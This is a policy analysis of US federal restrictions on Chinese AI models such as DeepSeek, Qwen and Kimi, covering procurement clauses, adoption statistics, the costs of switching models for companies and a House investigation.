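The defence act of December 2025 covers much of the defence work that the DHS order leaves out. Section 1532 of the act restricts contractors as well as military systems, though apparently only in their work for the Pentagon. The restriction does not depend on a FASCSA order, so a search of SAM for such orders may not reveal it. The FAR Council's version of clause 52.240-91 doesn't include it either. A defence contractor has to check the Pentagon's own contract terms or ask its contracting officer.

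Section 1532 also defines its coverage differently from the DHS order. Its definition depends partly on High-Flyer's shareholdings, while the DHS order refers to DeepSeek's affiliates and to third-party products. A company that works for both the Army and the Treasury would have to check its software against both definitions.

GSA's new AI clause could matter more for other Chinese models. It took effect on 19 October 2026, coincidentally the day the DeepSeek order became public, and GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue contract on 6 November. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product that includes one as a material feature, and the model handles government data. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only on its internal systems. Like the rewritten FAR, the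 clause is a class deviation, with formal rulemaking to follow.

The clause contains requirements about a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. A contractor need not pass these on to subcontractors for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training code and data as well as the weights. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that open-weight models do not get this exception. DeepSeek's main models and Qwen are released with their weights but without all their training data, so the exception does not seem to cover them. Will does not explain what the foreign-control requirements are, so it is hard to tell from her article whether they exclude a Chinese model or only require the contractor to disclose it.

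Other disclosure duties are clearer. The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours. It has seven days to report a change that makes the model's answers materially more biased, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance, so a contractor that replaced DeepSeek with a weaker model might have to report the switch. Contractors must also keep evidence of how they vetted their subcontractors, including the subcontractors' statements that they comply.

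During the consultation, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA accepted part of this argument. The final clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data, but GSA kept the requirements about where models come from.

A recent court ruling may also encourage wider restrictions. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a separate power in FASCSA. Such a designation can affect contractors quickly, and in March, as the government began a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's Claude, the National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* (2026) advised contractors to assess their use of the company's technology immediately.

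### Four companies

A start-up with no federal customers has no duties under the order. It may call DeepSeek's API, run the weights itself and sell products built on them.

The start-up's position may change if a customer uses its product in federal work. That customer should pass on the FASCSA clause, perhaps as a new term when the contract is renewed. The start-up would then have to keep DeepSeek out of whatever the customer uses for that work, or lose the business. It is unclear how far down the supply chain the clause is passed in practice. "Other contractual instruments" could include an ordinary online subscription, but a large software company that sells on standard terms may refuse to add a clause for one customer.

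A start-up that hopes to sell to the government later should also record where it has used DeepSeek. If DHS reads the order's undefined phrase about third-party products broadly, code generated with DeepSeek in 2026 could complicate a government sale several years later.

**A software vendor that sells one product to the Treasury and to private firms** has the most to do. Suppose the product summarises documents with a model the vendor fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights. The vendor should check which version of the clause is in its contract, then tell the Treasury's contracting officer about the model. Under the new clause, it must do so within 72 hours of identifying the problem. It also needs to replace the model in the Treasury's version. It could wait for the government to modify the contract first, but that would achieve little if the Treasury had already removed the product from its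 systems.

The vendor may keep DeepSeek in the version for private customers, but it must then test and update two versions of the product, each with a different model. If every customer uses the same online service, the vendor must make sure that the Treasury's documents never go to the DeepSeek model. Some vendors will probably decide that it's cheaper to replace DeepSeek for everyone, and their private customers will lose a model that no rule forbids them to use. Vendors will be most likely to do this where the replacement is nearly as good and costs about the same.

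It is less clear whether the vendor's programmers may use DeepSeek. If they use it to write a feature the Treasury ordered, this looks like use in performing the contract, even if the finished feature contains no AI. The connection to the contract is weaker if they use it to improve the general product, which the vendor would have done anyway. The safest course is to keep DeepSeek away from any code that goes into the Treasury's version, but that version and the general one probably share most of their code.

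Switching the Treasury's version to Qwen would satisfy the DHS order, because Qwen is made by Alibaba, not DeepSeek. But it might not satisfy GSA's AI clause, which is likely to apply if the Treasury buys the product through GSA's catalogue. A model from the US or an allied country would be less risky.

**A consultancy that uses DeepSeek only for its own marketing** can keep it if its federal clients are civilian agencies. Writing advertisements is not part of performing a contract, and GSA's clause does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. The consultancy still has to search SAM every three months and make a reasonable inquiry, which should confirm that consultants on federal projects have not used the marketing team's account. If one of them has pasted a client's draft into DeepSeek, the consultancy has probably sent government information to China and, if the order already applied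 to that contract, has breached the clause. Keeping accounts separate and blocking DeepSeek for project staff would reduce this risk.

Bids for federal work are hard to classify because they are both marketing and the start of a contract. A bidder states that it does not propose to provide or use a prohibited product "in response to this solicitation". This phrase most naturally refers to the work on offer, not to writing the bid. But it could be read the other way, and the consultancy would lose little by writing its federal bids with another model. The consultancy may also have to report any use "during contract performance", which is harder to avoid without asking the contracting officer or giving up DeepSeek altogether.

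If the Huawei rule applied to DeepSeek, the consultancy would have to stop using it even for advertisements.

A subcontractor that runs Qwen does not breach the DHS order, which names only DeepSeek. But it should check exactly which model it has, because some of DeepSeek's smaller R1 models have "Qwen" in their names. The subcontractor may not use those models in work for a civilian agency once the clause and the order apply.

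If the subcontractor uses an ordinary Qwen model, its duties depend on what the model is used for. If Qwen handles government data in an AI product that an agency is buying under GSA's clause, the prime contractor has to pass the clause, including its foreign-control requirements, on to the subcontractor, and will probably ask for a written statement about the model. If the subcontractor uses Qwen only for its own accounts, neither the GSA clause nor the DHS order prohibits this. On defence work, the subcontractor would need to check whether its contract now reflects any Pentagon guidance on other Chinese developers, which section 1532 left optional.

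The prime contractor may still forbid Alibaba's Qwen. It is responsible to the government for the whole job and may prefer banning all Chinese models to checking each one. The subcontractor could point out that the order does not mention Alibaba, but the prime contractor can choose another supplier.

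## Why US companies use Chinese open models and what replacing them would cost

A company that drops a Chinese model because of a contract clause, a prime contractor or its own lawyers usually needs a replacement. The cost of switching depends on what the company used the model for, how it ran the model and how good the alternatives are. The effect on US business overall also depends on how many companies use Chinese models, and estimates of that vary widely.

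### Four ways to measure adoption

Here, a company has adopted a Chinese model if it regularly uses one in its own work or in something it sells. Downloading a model to try it out doesn't count. None of the usual measures fits this definition well.

Downloads are the easiest measure of use to collect. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to the site's March 2026 study, which Fortune (2026) cited in July. But downloads don't show how much a model is used, because a company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated test may download the same model every night. The 41% also covers developers all over the world, not just those in the US.

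**Surveys** can separate American companies from the rest, but the results depend on who answers and what counts as use. AI Productivity's *80% of US AI Startups Now Use Chinese Open-Source Models, Congress Warned* credits its headline figure to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Start-ups that build AI products are hardly typical of American business. A small change in the question could also change the answer a lot. For instance, if the 80% applied only to start-ups that use open models, and a quarter of start-ups used them, then 20% of all start-ups would be using Chinese open models.

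**Spending** is a good measure of how much companies use closed models, whose developers charge for every use, but a poor measure for open ones. A company that runs free weights pays for computing, and its cloud bill may look the same whichever model it runs.

**Tokens** come closest to measuring actual use. The best-known figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through a single API and switch between them easily. One widely repeated figure, which covers only the first week of July 2026, is that Chinese models handled 63% of the tokens that US companies sent through OpenRouter. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) attributes it to GuruFocus, a financial data company, which put the share a year earlier at less than 10%. Bloomberg estimated the July share at roughly 60%.

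CNBC found a lower share on the same platform. According to Park's summary of CNBC's investigation for the news site Forkast, Chinese models had handled at least 30% of enterprise tokens every week since 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. The share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Both CNBC and GuruFocus found very fast growth. CNBC published its figures on 7 July, so its data probably stop just before or during the week that GuruFocus measured. The share might have jumped from 46% to 63% in a few days, but it seems more likely that the two counted different customers or classified models differently.

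OpenRouter's data leave out most of the ways companies buy AI, such as paying OpenAI directly or buying Claude subscriptions for staff. This probably makes the Chinese share look too high, especially as people who choose a service built for switching between models are likely to care more than most about price. The data also leave out companies that run Chinese models on their own or rented servers, which has the opposite effect, but nobody knows how large that group is.

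Even on OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of spending is much smaller than their 63% share of tokens. Park says Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If that range applied to every token in the week GuruFocus reported on, Chinese models would have received 15% to 41% of the spending. Cheap models also attract bulk work that a company might not do at higher prices, such as summarising every customer call instead of a sample.

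By the summer of 2026, Chinese models had become common among American developers who compare models from different providers, but that does not mean most American companies relied on them. Steve Hou of the data company Silicon Data thought their use in the United States was still limited.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The evidence is better for three companies. In April 2026, two House committees began investigating how American businesses use Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November in a report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The foreword, by the House Homeland Security Committee, describes a review of company documents, written answers and internal evaluation records, as well as briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere.

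Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, and the committee chairmen cited this remark when they opened their inquiry, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). They added DoorDash in July after one of its founders wrote online about using a Chinese model. Because the committees did not choose the companies at random, the three cases help show how companies use the models but can't be used to estimate how many do.

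**Airbnb** runs customised versions of Qwen on a service provider's servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees acknowledged that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Airbnb had therefore already addressed governments' main objection to the DeepSeek app.

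DoorDash's engineers had tested, or at least downloaded, models from six or more developers in China. The company told the committees that 25 families of Chinese models were in approved use at a level it called "non-trivial", which Bot Mutiny reports as a minimum of $5,000 per family in computing and serving costs. All 25 could therefore have cost as little as $125,000, a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size, although some may have cost far more. The number of families is evidence that DoorDash's engineers choose freely among Chinese models, but not that the company depends on all of them.

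DoorDash's estimates of how long it would take to stop using Chinese models are more useful. The company said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but one, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months. A company under investigation for using Chinese models has a reason to play down its dependence on them, which makes the six-month estimate more believable. The estimates also suggest that replacement time depends less on the number of models than on how closely each is tied to other software.

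The third company, **Anysphere**, makes Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI. It built Cursor's flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. According to the committees, the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, Cursor customers might have thought they were using an American company's own technology. The DHS order wouldn't cover Composer 2, because Moonshot is not DeepSeek, but another vendor could just as easily build a product on DeepSeek's weights under a new name.

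IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid nothing to a Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. The licences require no fee for this kind of use, so Airbnb instead pays whoever provides its servers. The reported statements do not cover Anysphere.

### How the developers earn money

Chinese developers charge customers who use their models through the developers' own services. Many businesses prefer this to running a model themselves because they pay less when they use it less. Customers who start with a free version of Qwen may later pay for the more advanced one on Alibaba's cloud. If Alibaba follows Moonshot in charging large hosting providers, a company like Airbnb could pay Alibaba indirectly, through higher prices from its provider.

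Outside funding also helps Chinese developers keep their prices low. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was trying to raise $7.4 billion in August 2026 at a valuation of $74 billion. The House report argues that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, and that state investment funds and subsidised computing help keep them going. The chairmen see this as a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. But American AI companies have also sold services at a loss to win customers, so low prices alone don't prove that intention.

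Whether the low prices will last may matter more to American users. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concluded in December 2025 that it was uncertain whether the developers' business plans were viable in the long term. A price rise would hurt companies that pay by the token or want the next version of a model, but not those content with the weights they have already downloaded.

### Why companies choose Chinese models

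Most companies give price as their main reason for using Chinese models. Lindy, an American start-up with just over two dozen employees, found it was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll. In June 2026 it moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4. In Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), Lindy's founder called V4 "just 10x cheaper" and said the change had saved millions of dollars. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also said it was switching to Chinese models to cut costs.

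Quality must matter as well as price, because Lindy and Coinbase could have saved money with a worse model from anywhere. DoorDash's AI research lab reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 both performed better and cost less than the older Anthropic models it had used, according to Quartz (2026). DoorDash gave Kimi its lower-level work. A company that divides its work this way could stop using the Chinese model without rebuilding everything, but it would need another cheap model for the routine work.

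Companies can also customise open-weight models in ways that closed models do not allow. Airbnb could fine-tune Qwen on its own support cases because it had the model's parameters. Some closed developers offer fine-tuning as a service, but they decide which models customers may adjust and how long those models stay available. In Fortune (2026) in August, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology named cost and "fine-tunability" as the main reasons for adoption.

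On 12 June 2026, an export-control directive from the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide. A group of senators warned that unpredictable rules for American models would push businesses towards foreign ones. Bresnick, responding to them, thought the high prices of the leading American models mattered more. The timing partly supports him, since the Chinese share on OpenRouter had been at or above 30% for four months before the directive. Still, the directive gave businesses a new reason to prefer models whose weights they could keep.

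The two committees' letter to DoorDash, published with the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), recognises that American companies may choose these models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies was harsher, telling Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that companies will always ignore security for a lower initial cost. Airbnb's decision to use American servers is a counterexample, at least for data security.

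### How much of this use is DeepSeek's

The order names only DeepSeek, but the 41%, 63% and 80% figures cover Chinese developers as a group. DeepSeek's own share is therefore smaller than any of these figures and seems to vary with the type of use.

DeepSeek was widely used by customers who pay by the token. In one week of June 2026, the four most-used models on OpenRouter came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi, according to Fortune (2026). The ranking covers customers worldwide, so it isn't direct evidence about American companies. Alibaba and Moonshot, whose models feature most prominently in the House report, had no model in the top four.

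The ranking also changed quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it immediately topped a leaderboard based on developers' blind comparisons of models' work on websites, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Mozilla's technology chief had been using a Zhipu model for routine work such as managing his calendar, but within days of the release he was using Kimi K3 for many everyday tasks. A user who switches between Chinese models this easily would not lose much if one of them became unavailable.

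Qwen appears stronger among companies that modify a model and run it themselves, such as Airbnb. AI Productivity counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, and Minevich (2026), in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*, puts Qwen's downloads at over a billion. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but a derived model is somewhat better evidence because someone has put work into it.

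A company that calls a model through an API can often switch by changing a few lines of code and adjusting its prompts, the written instructions it sends to the model. Replacing a fine-tuned model takes more work. If most of DeepSeek's American users call it through an API, they could switch quickly, and more easily than Airbnb could replace Qwen.

### Prices and test results

DeepSeek is much cheaper than the leading American models and cheaper than its strongest Chinese competitor. According to Park, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller of the V4 models, cost $0.14 per million input tokens in July 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5.00. Traders Union, a financial website, put the price of DeepSeek's flagship model that summer at $0.87 per million output tokens, about one sixtieth of the price of Anthropic's Fable 5, which implies roughly $52 for Fable 5.

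At $10 per million output tokens, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about eleven times as much as DeepSeek's flagship did in the summer, but only a fifth as much as Fable 5. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, already cost nearly as much as mid-range American models. The best Chinese models are no longer extremely cheap, and a company that replaced DeepSeek with Kimi would probably pay more, though it would get a stronger model.

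These prices are per token, so the cost of a task also depends on how much text the model generates. One model may reason longer than another before it answers, and developers charge for that reasoning as output. Large customers also negotiate discounts. A company can only find out what a switch would cost by running its own work through both models.

American open models were weaker than Chinese ones in the summer and autumn of 2026. Those from Meta, Google and Nvidia trailed in tests of coding, general intelligence and carrying out tasks independently, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). In the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. By then, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored higher than even the closed GPT-6 Astra on another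 index.

One explanation is that closed models are easier to make money from. As Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) points out, their developers can charge for every query, while anyone can download an open model. There were signs of change by July. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had just released its first model with open weights. Nvidia had its Nemotron models, and OpenAI had published some weights the year before, but Reflection AI, valued at $25 billion, had not yet released anything.

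On 1 December 2026, Amazon introduced Ergo, an open-weight model that it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo completed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85%. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

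A programmer who relies on AI for difficult work would notice the gap between 65% and 85%. That gap might matter very little to a company that uses AI to sort emails or summarise calls, and Ergo could replace DeepSeek for those tasks at a modest price. Ergo came out six weeks after the order became public, so a company that reacted in October had fewer American choices than it would have now.

### The $12 billion estimate

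In the summer of 2026, as Washington considered restricting Chinese open models, news reports cited an estimate by Daniel Yue, a professor at Georgia Tech, that losing them could cost American businesses up to $12 billion a year. The South China Morning Post published the estimate, and *EUA avaliam banir modelos chineses de IA aberta* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik Brasil, summarised it.

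Yue calculated that OpenRouter's users would pay about $2 billion more a year if they had to give up Chinese models. He then extrapolated to the whole American economy and got a range from $3 billion to the headline figure of $12 billion, depending on how heavily the country relies on these models.

The extrapolation is the weakest step. The $3 billion estimate requires the extra cost across the economy to be one and a half times the $2 billion cost on OpenRouter, and the $12 billion estimate requires it to be six times that cost. Nobody has measured this ratio, because companies that run downloaded weights leave no central record. Yue called the numbers approximations for this reason.

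The $2 billion estimate is more reliable but still depends on how customers would respond. It is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the gap between Chinese and replacement prices, so it falls if the gap narrows. Kimi K3's higher prices had already narrowed it, and Ergo did not exist when Yue made his estimate. Some companies would also respond to higher prices by using less AI. If they dropped a task because it was no longer worth the money, their loss would be smaller than the price increase they avoided, so a calculation that assumes they would all keep buying the same number of tokens overstates the loss.

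Ben Cera, the founder of the start-up Polsia, said that Chinese open models had cut its monthly AI bill from $1.2 million to $100,000, a saving of $13.2 million a year. About 150 companies would have to save that much to reach the $2 billion, and about 900 to reach the $12 billion. Neither number is absurd, but Polsia's AI bill is unusually large for a start-up.

Experts disagreed about the wider effects. Hou expected a small direct impact because he thought few American businesses used the models, but Jaya Gupta of the investment firm Foundation Capital feared a much larger one. She argued that many important American systems need open models that run locally, and that demand for AI could collapse if the government banned those models. She said this would hurt data centre companies that had borrowed heavily in expectation of that demand. Her argument assumes a sudden, total ban, and would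 be much weaker if companies had time to switch to other models.

American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, cites a study with an even larger figure. The study found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, and that users could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed to open models. Yue, by contrast, estimated what users would lose by switching back. The study's open models also include American ones, which would remain available.

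Yue's estimate is therefore a reasonable rough guide to the cost of a ban on all Chinese models. It does not measure the cost of the DeepSeek order, which leaves private companies free to use any Chinese model. Even if every American business voluntarily gave up DeepSeek, the bills of those that switched to Qwen or Kimi would rise much less than Yue assumed.

### One company's bill

To compare the running costs and one-off costs of a switch, suppose a company uses DeepSeek V4 Flash to summarise 250,000 support cases a day, the same number as Airbnb. If each case has 2,000 tokens of input and a 200-token summary, the company sends 15 billion tokens and receives 1.5 billion in a 30-day month. These token counts are assumptions, and Airbnb's real bill could be quite different because it runs Qwen on rented servers.

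At $0.14 per million tokens, the input costs $2,100 a month. The output adds about $1,300 if it costs $0.87 per million tokens, which is the price of DeepSeek's larger model and so probably a little too high. In total, the company pays DeepSeek roughly $3,400 a month.

With Kimi K3.1 Pro, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same work would cost $30,000 for input and $15,000 for output. With GPT-5.5, the input would cost $75,000, and the output would add $37,500 if OpenAI's output price is five times its input price, as Moonshot's is. The GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek prices date from the summer, and OpenAI has since released newer models. A fourth possibility is a hypothetical American open model that costs a tenth as much as GPT-5.5, the ratio reported for Ergo and Opus 5.5.

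The company also has to make sure the new model works. Its engineers would collect old cases, run them through the new model, compare the summaries and rewrite the prompts until the results were good enough. Suppose an engineer costs $20,000 a month, including overheads. Two engineers working for three weeks would cost $30,000. Running 20,000 test cases five times would cost about $1,500 at GPT-5.5's prices, and paying people to check 3,000 of the summaries might cost another $4,000, bringing the total to $35,500.

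If the model is part of a larger system, the work could take six months, as DoorDash estimated for one of its models. Two engineers would then cost $240,000, for a total of $245,500. Replacing a fine-tuned model would probably cost more, because the company would also have to train the replacement.

| Replacement for DeepSeek V4 Flash | Monthly bill | Extra running cost in a year | First-year cost, simple switch | First-year cost, embedded model |
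|---|---|---|---|---|
| American open model at a tenth of GPT-5.5's price | $11,250 | $94,000 | $130,000 | $340,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $45,000 | $499,000 | $535,000 | $745,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | $112,500 | $1,309,000 | $1,345,000 | $1,555,000 |

The choice of replacement affects the company's costs more than the engineering work does. GPT-5.5 would cost over $1.3 million in the first year even if the switch went smoothly. With a cheap American model, the whole change might cost $130,000, and engineers' time would become the main expense if the model were embedded. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are also much more capable than this company needs. If it is happy with V4 Flash, it would probably look for another small, cheap model, possibly from Alibaba or an American developer.

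For a smaller company, engineering would be a larger share of the cost of switching. With a tenth as many cases, the DeepSeek bill would be about $340 a month and the GPT-5.5 bill $11,250, but replacing an embedded model would still take two engineers six months and cost $240,000. That one-off cost would equal nearly two years of the increase in the token bill. Such a company might keep DeepSeek as long as it legally could, or drop the feature.

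A company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers pays for hardware, power and staff whichever model it uses. If the replacement is about the same size, the company's running costs will hardly change, and nearly all the expense of switching will be testing and retuning.

A company that replaces DeepSeek with Kimi or Qwen may have to switch again if the federal government later restricts those models. For the embedded system in the example, two switches would cost about $491,000 in engineering and testing alone. A company that thinks further restrictions are likely therefore has a financial reason to choose an American model the first time, even if a Chinese one is better and still legal.

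## Further restrictions on Chinese models, in force and proposed

A company that expects Washington to restrict Qwen or Kimi next has a reason to avoid them now. By early December 2026, federal agencies had put several Chinese AI developers on official lists and accused some of copying American models, but ordinary private companies could still use their open-weight models. Stronger measures existed only as recommendations, bills or plans that officials had described to reporters.

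### Official lists and warnings

Every year the Pentagon publishes a list of what it calls Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The latest list, published on 10 June in the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), includes Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime and Huawei, all of which develop AI, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax. A company doesn't have to make weapons to be listed. The Pentagon says it listed Alibaba because the company is affiliated with China's industry ministry and, indirectly, with the agency that supervises state-owned companies.

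DeepSeek's absence from the June list is a little surprising. In December 2025, a group of congressional Republicans asked the Pentagon to list it and 16 other companies, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The robot maker Unitree, which they also named, is on the June list. The notice gives no reasons for omissions. DeepSeek may have failed one of the legal tests, such as the requirement that a listed company operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The Pentagon is less likely to have changed its mind at the last minute, because it had announced an almost identical list in February before withdrawing it.

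That history comes from the law firm DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026), which also says that listing a company does not itself prohibit anything. The 188 listed entities may lose federal contracts and grants, most clearly at the Pentagon, and other agencies consult the list when they screen investments or approve equipment. Listing does not stop Airbnb from running Qwen on rented servers. It also did not keep Alibaba out of civilian government. Reuters reported in September that a federal website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

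The Commerce Department's Entity List is binding, but it restricts what Americans may send to a foreign company, and downloading a model's weights doesn't require sending anything. Zhipu is already on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's November report. Yet Coinbase's chief executive has said that his company runs Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in production, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. A listing could still complicate a closer relationship, such as a licensing deal in which the American company sends software or technical data to the developer.

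In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories to the Entity List. Officials held back after colleagues objected to the likely effect on the market, but the idea was under discussion again by July 2026.

The three lists treat the main developers quite differently:

| Developer | DHS order | Pentagon's list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Named | Not listed | Considered, no listing reported |
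| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not named | Listed | No listing reported |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Not named | Not listed | No listing reported |
| Zhipu (GLM) | Not named | Not listed | Listed |

A company therefore can't treat one list as a guide to the others. If it replaced DeepSeek with Qwen to avoid the DHS order, it would move to a developer that the Pentagon officially regards as a military company.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a nonbinding advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from, to collect the American models' answers. An American company that runs one of these developers' models has not done any of this itself, and the advisory does not make its use of the model illegal.

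The advisory could, however, help the government justify sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. The same month, the director of the White House science office said that Moonshot might have run a covert platform for such distillation, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Sanctions can go much further than the Entity List because they can forbid Americans to do any business with the target. If Moonshot were sanctioned in this way, an American cloud host that pays it a share of revenue would have to stop paying. It is less clear what would happen to a company that had downloaded free weights and never dealt with the developer.

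### The reported plan to apply pressure

On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios reported that the Trump administration had revived its efforts against Chinese models. Officials had earlier considered the Entity List additions, an advisory from the NSA and the White House's cyber office to discourage the use of Chinese models, and an executive order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. Internal opposition had stalled all three.

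The officials now hoped to persuade American companies to drop the models. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the Axios report, government sources thought procurement rules, threats of Entity List additions and public pressure on companies using Chinese models might make a formal ban unnecessary. They also planned to draw attention to possible backdoors and weak security. A CNBC article from the same month, quoted by Slashdot, reported that the administration could extend procurement bans to private companies that serve the government.

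These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, so they show what some officials wanted rather than what the administration had decided. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, openly disagreed, arguing that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

Mullin's order, dated 24 July, four days after the Axios report, and the distillation advisory in September both fit the plan. But the order was probably under way before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so it seems unlikely to have been a response to that model. The order first needed a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, and according to Johnson, Mullin's letter dates from 26 June.

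In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed another idea, requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the idea was meant to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. According to AsiaOne, which carried the story, it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

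Unlike the DeepSeek order, a formal disclosure rule would apply to companies with no connection to the government. The rule would have to define a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters, the owner of Reuters, uses a version of Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained" and runs entirely on its own infrastructure, and it might reasonably regard the result as its own model. The rule would be easy to follow for a company that knew which models it was running, but a company that buys software from someone else may not know that it contains a Chinese model.

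The liability order would probably have a greater effect than disclosure, though both would leave the models legal. A cloud host would have to price in the risk of paying for a customer's breach, and might decide not to offer a model that earns it only a small margin. There is no report that the president has signed such an order.

### Why a ban would be hard to enforce

Officials also have a practical reason to prefer pressure, because downloadable weights are harder to control than DeepSeek's own service. The government could restrict the service fairly effectively by keeping the app out of app stores and blocking payments, although individuals could still reach the website through a virtual private network, which hides their location. Copies of the weights are on Hugging Face and file-sharing networks, and a company can run one in a data centre with no internet connection, where regulators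 would be unlikely to notice it.

Export controls face the same difficulty. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still work once weights are public, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

A ban would also need to define when a modified model still counts as Chinese. Companies fine-tune a Chinese model, compress it or train another model on its answers, often using their own data as well. At some point the result stops being a Chinese model in any useful sense, but there is no agreement on where that point is. The DHS order's phrase about products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" shows how difficult it is to write a definition.

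Still, I would not conclude from this that a ban would fail.

Large companies have auditors, lawyers and employees who might report them, so most would probably obey a ban even if nobody could inspect their servers. Smaller companies usually rent the expensive chips that the biggest models need, and the government could reach many of them by regulating a fairly small number of cloud hosts. Tom's Hardware points out that a company trying to get round a ban through a subsidiary would face cloud providers' identity checks and US export controls. Outsiders can also sometimes recognise a renamed model, as happened with Cursor's Composer 2. A ban would miss many individuals and some offline use but could stop much of the commercial use.

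### The House investigation

Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, announced their investigation on 29 April 2026. Their letter to Anysphere was mainly about distillation. They argued that copying an American model this way can reproduce its abilities without the safeguards that stop it from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. In their letter to Airbnb, they more harshly criticized the company's choice to use Chinese models, writing that American firms using them were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state".

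By the end of July the chairmen had moderated their position. They described their discussions with Airbnb and Anysphere as productive. In their letter to DoorDash they called for stronger American open-weight models, closer scrutiny of companies' reliance on Chinese ones, and "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications".

The 20 November report kept to that approach in its recommendations, though its language was more alarming. The foreword compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The chairmen think AI could be worse because models are harder to trace than radio equipment. Their point about tracing is fair, but their evidence on the cost of replacement is mixed, since DoorDash told them it could replace most of its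 Chinese models almost immediately.

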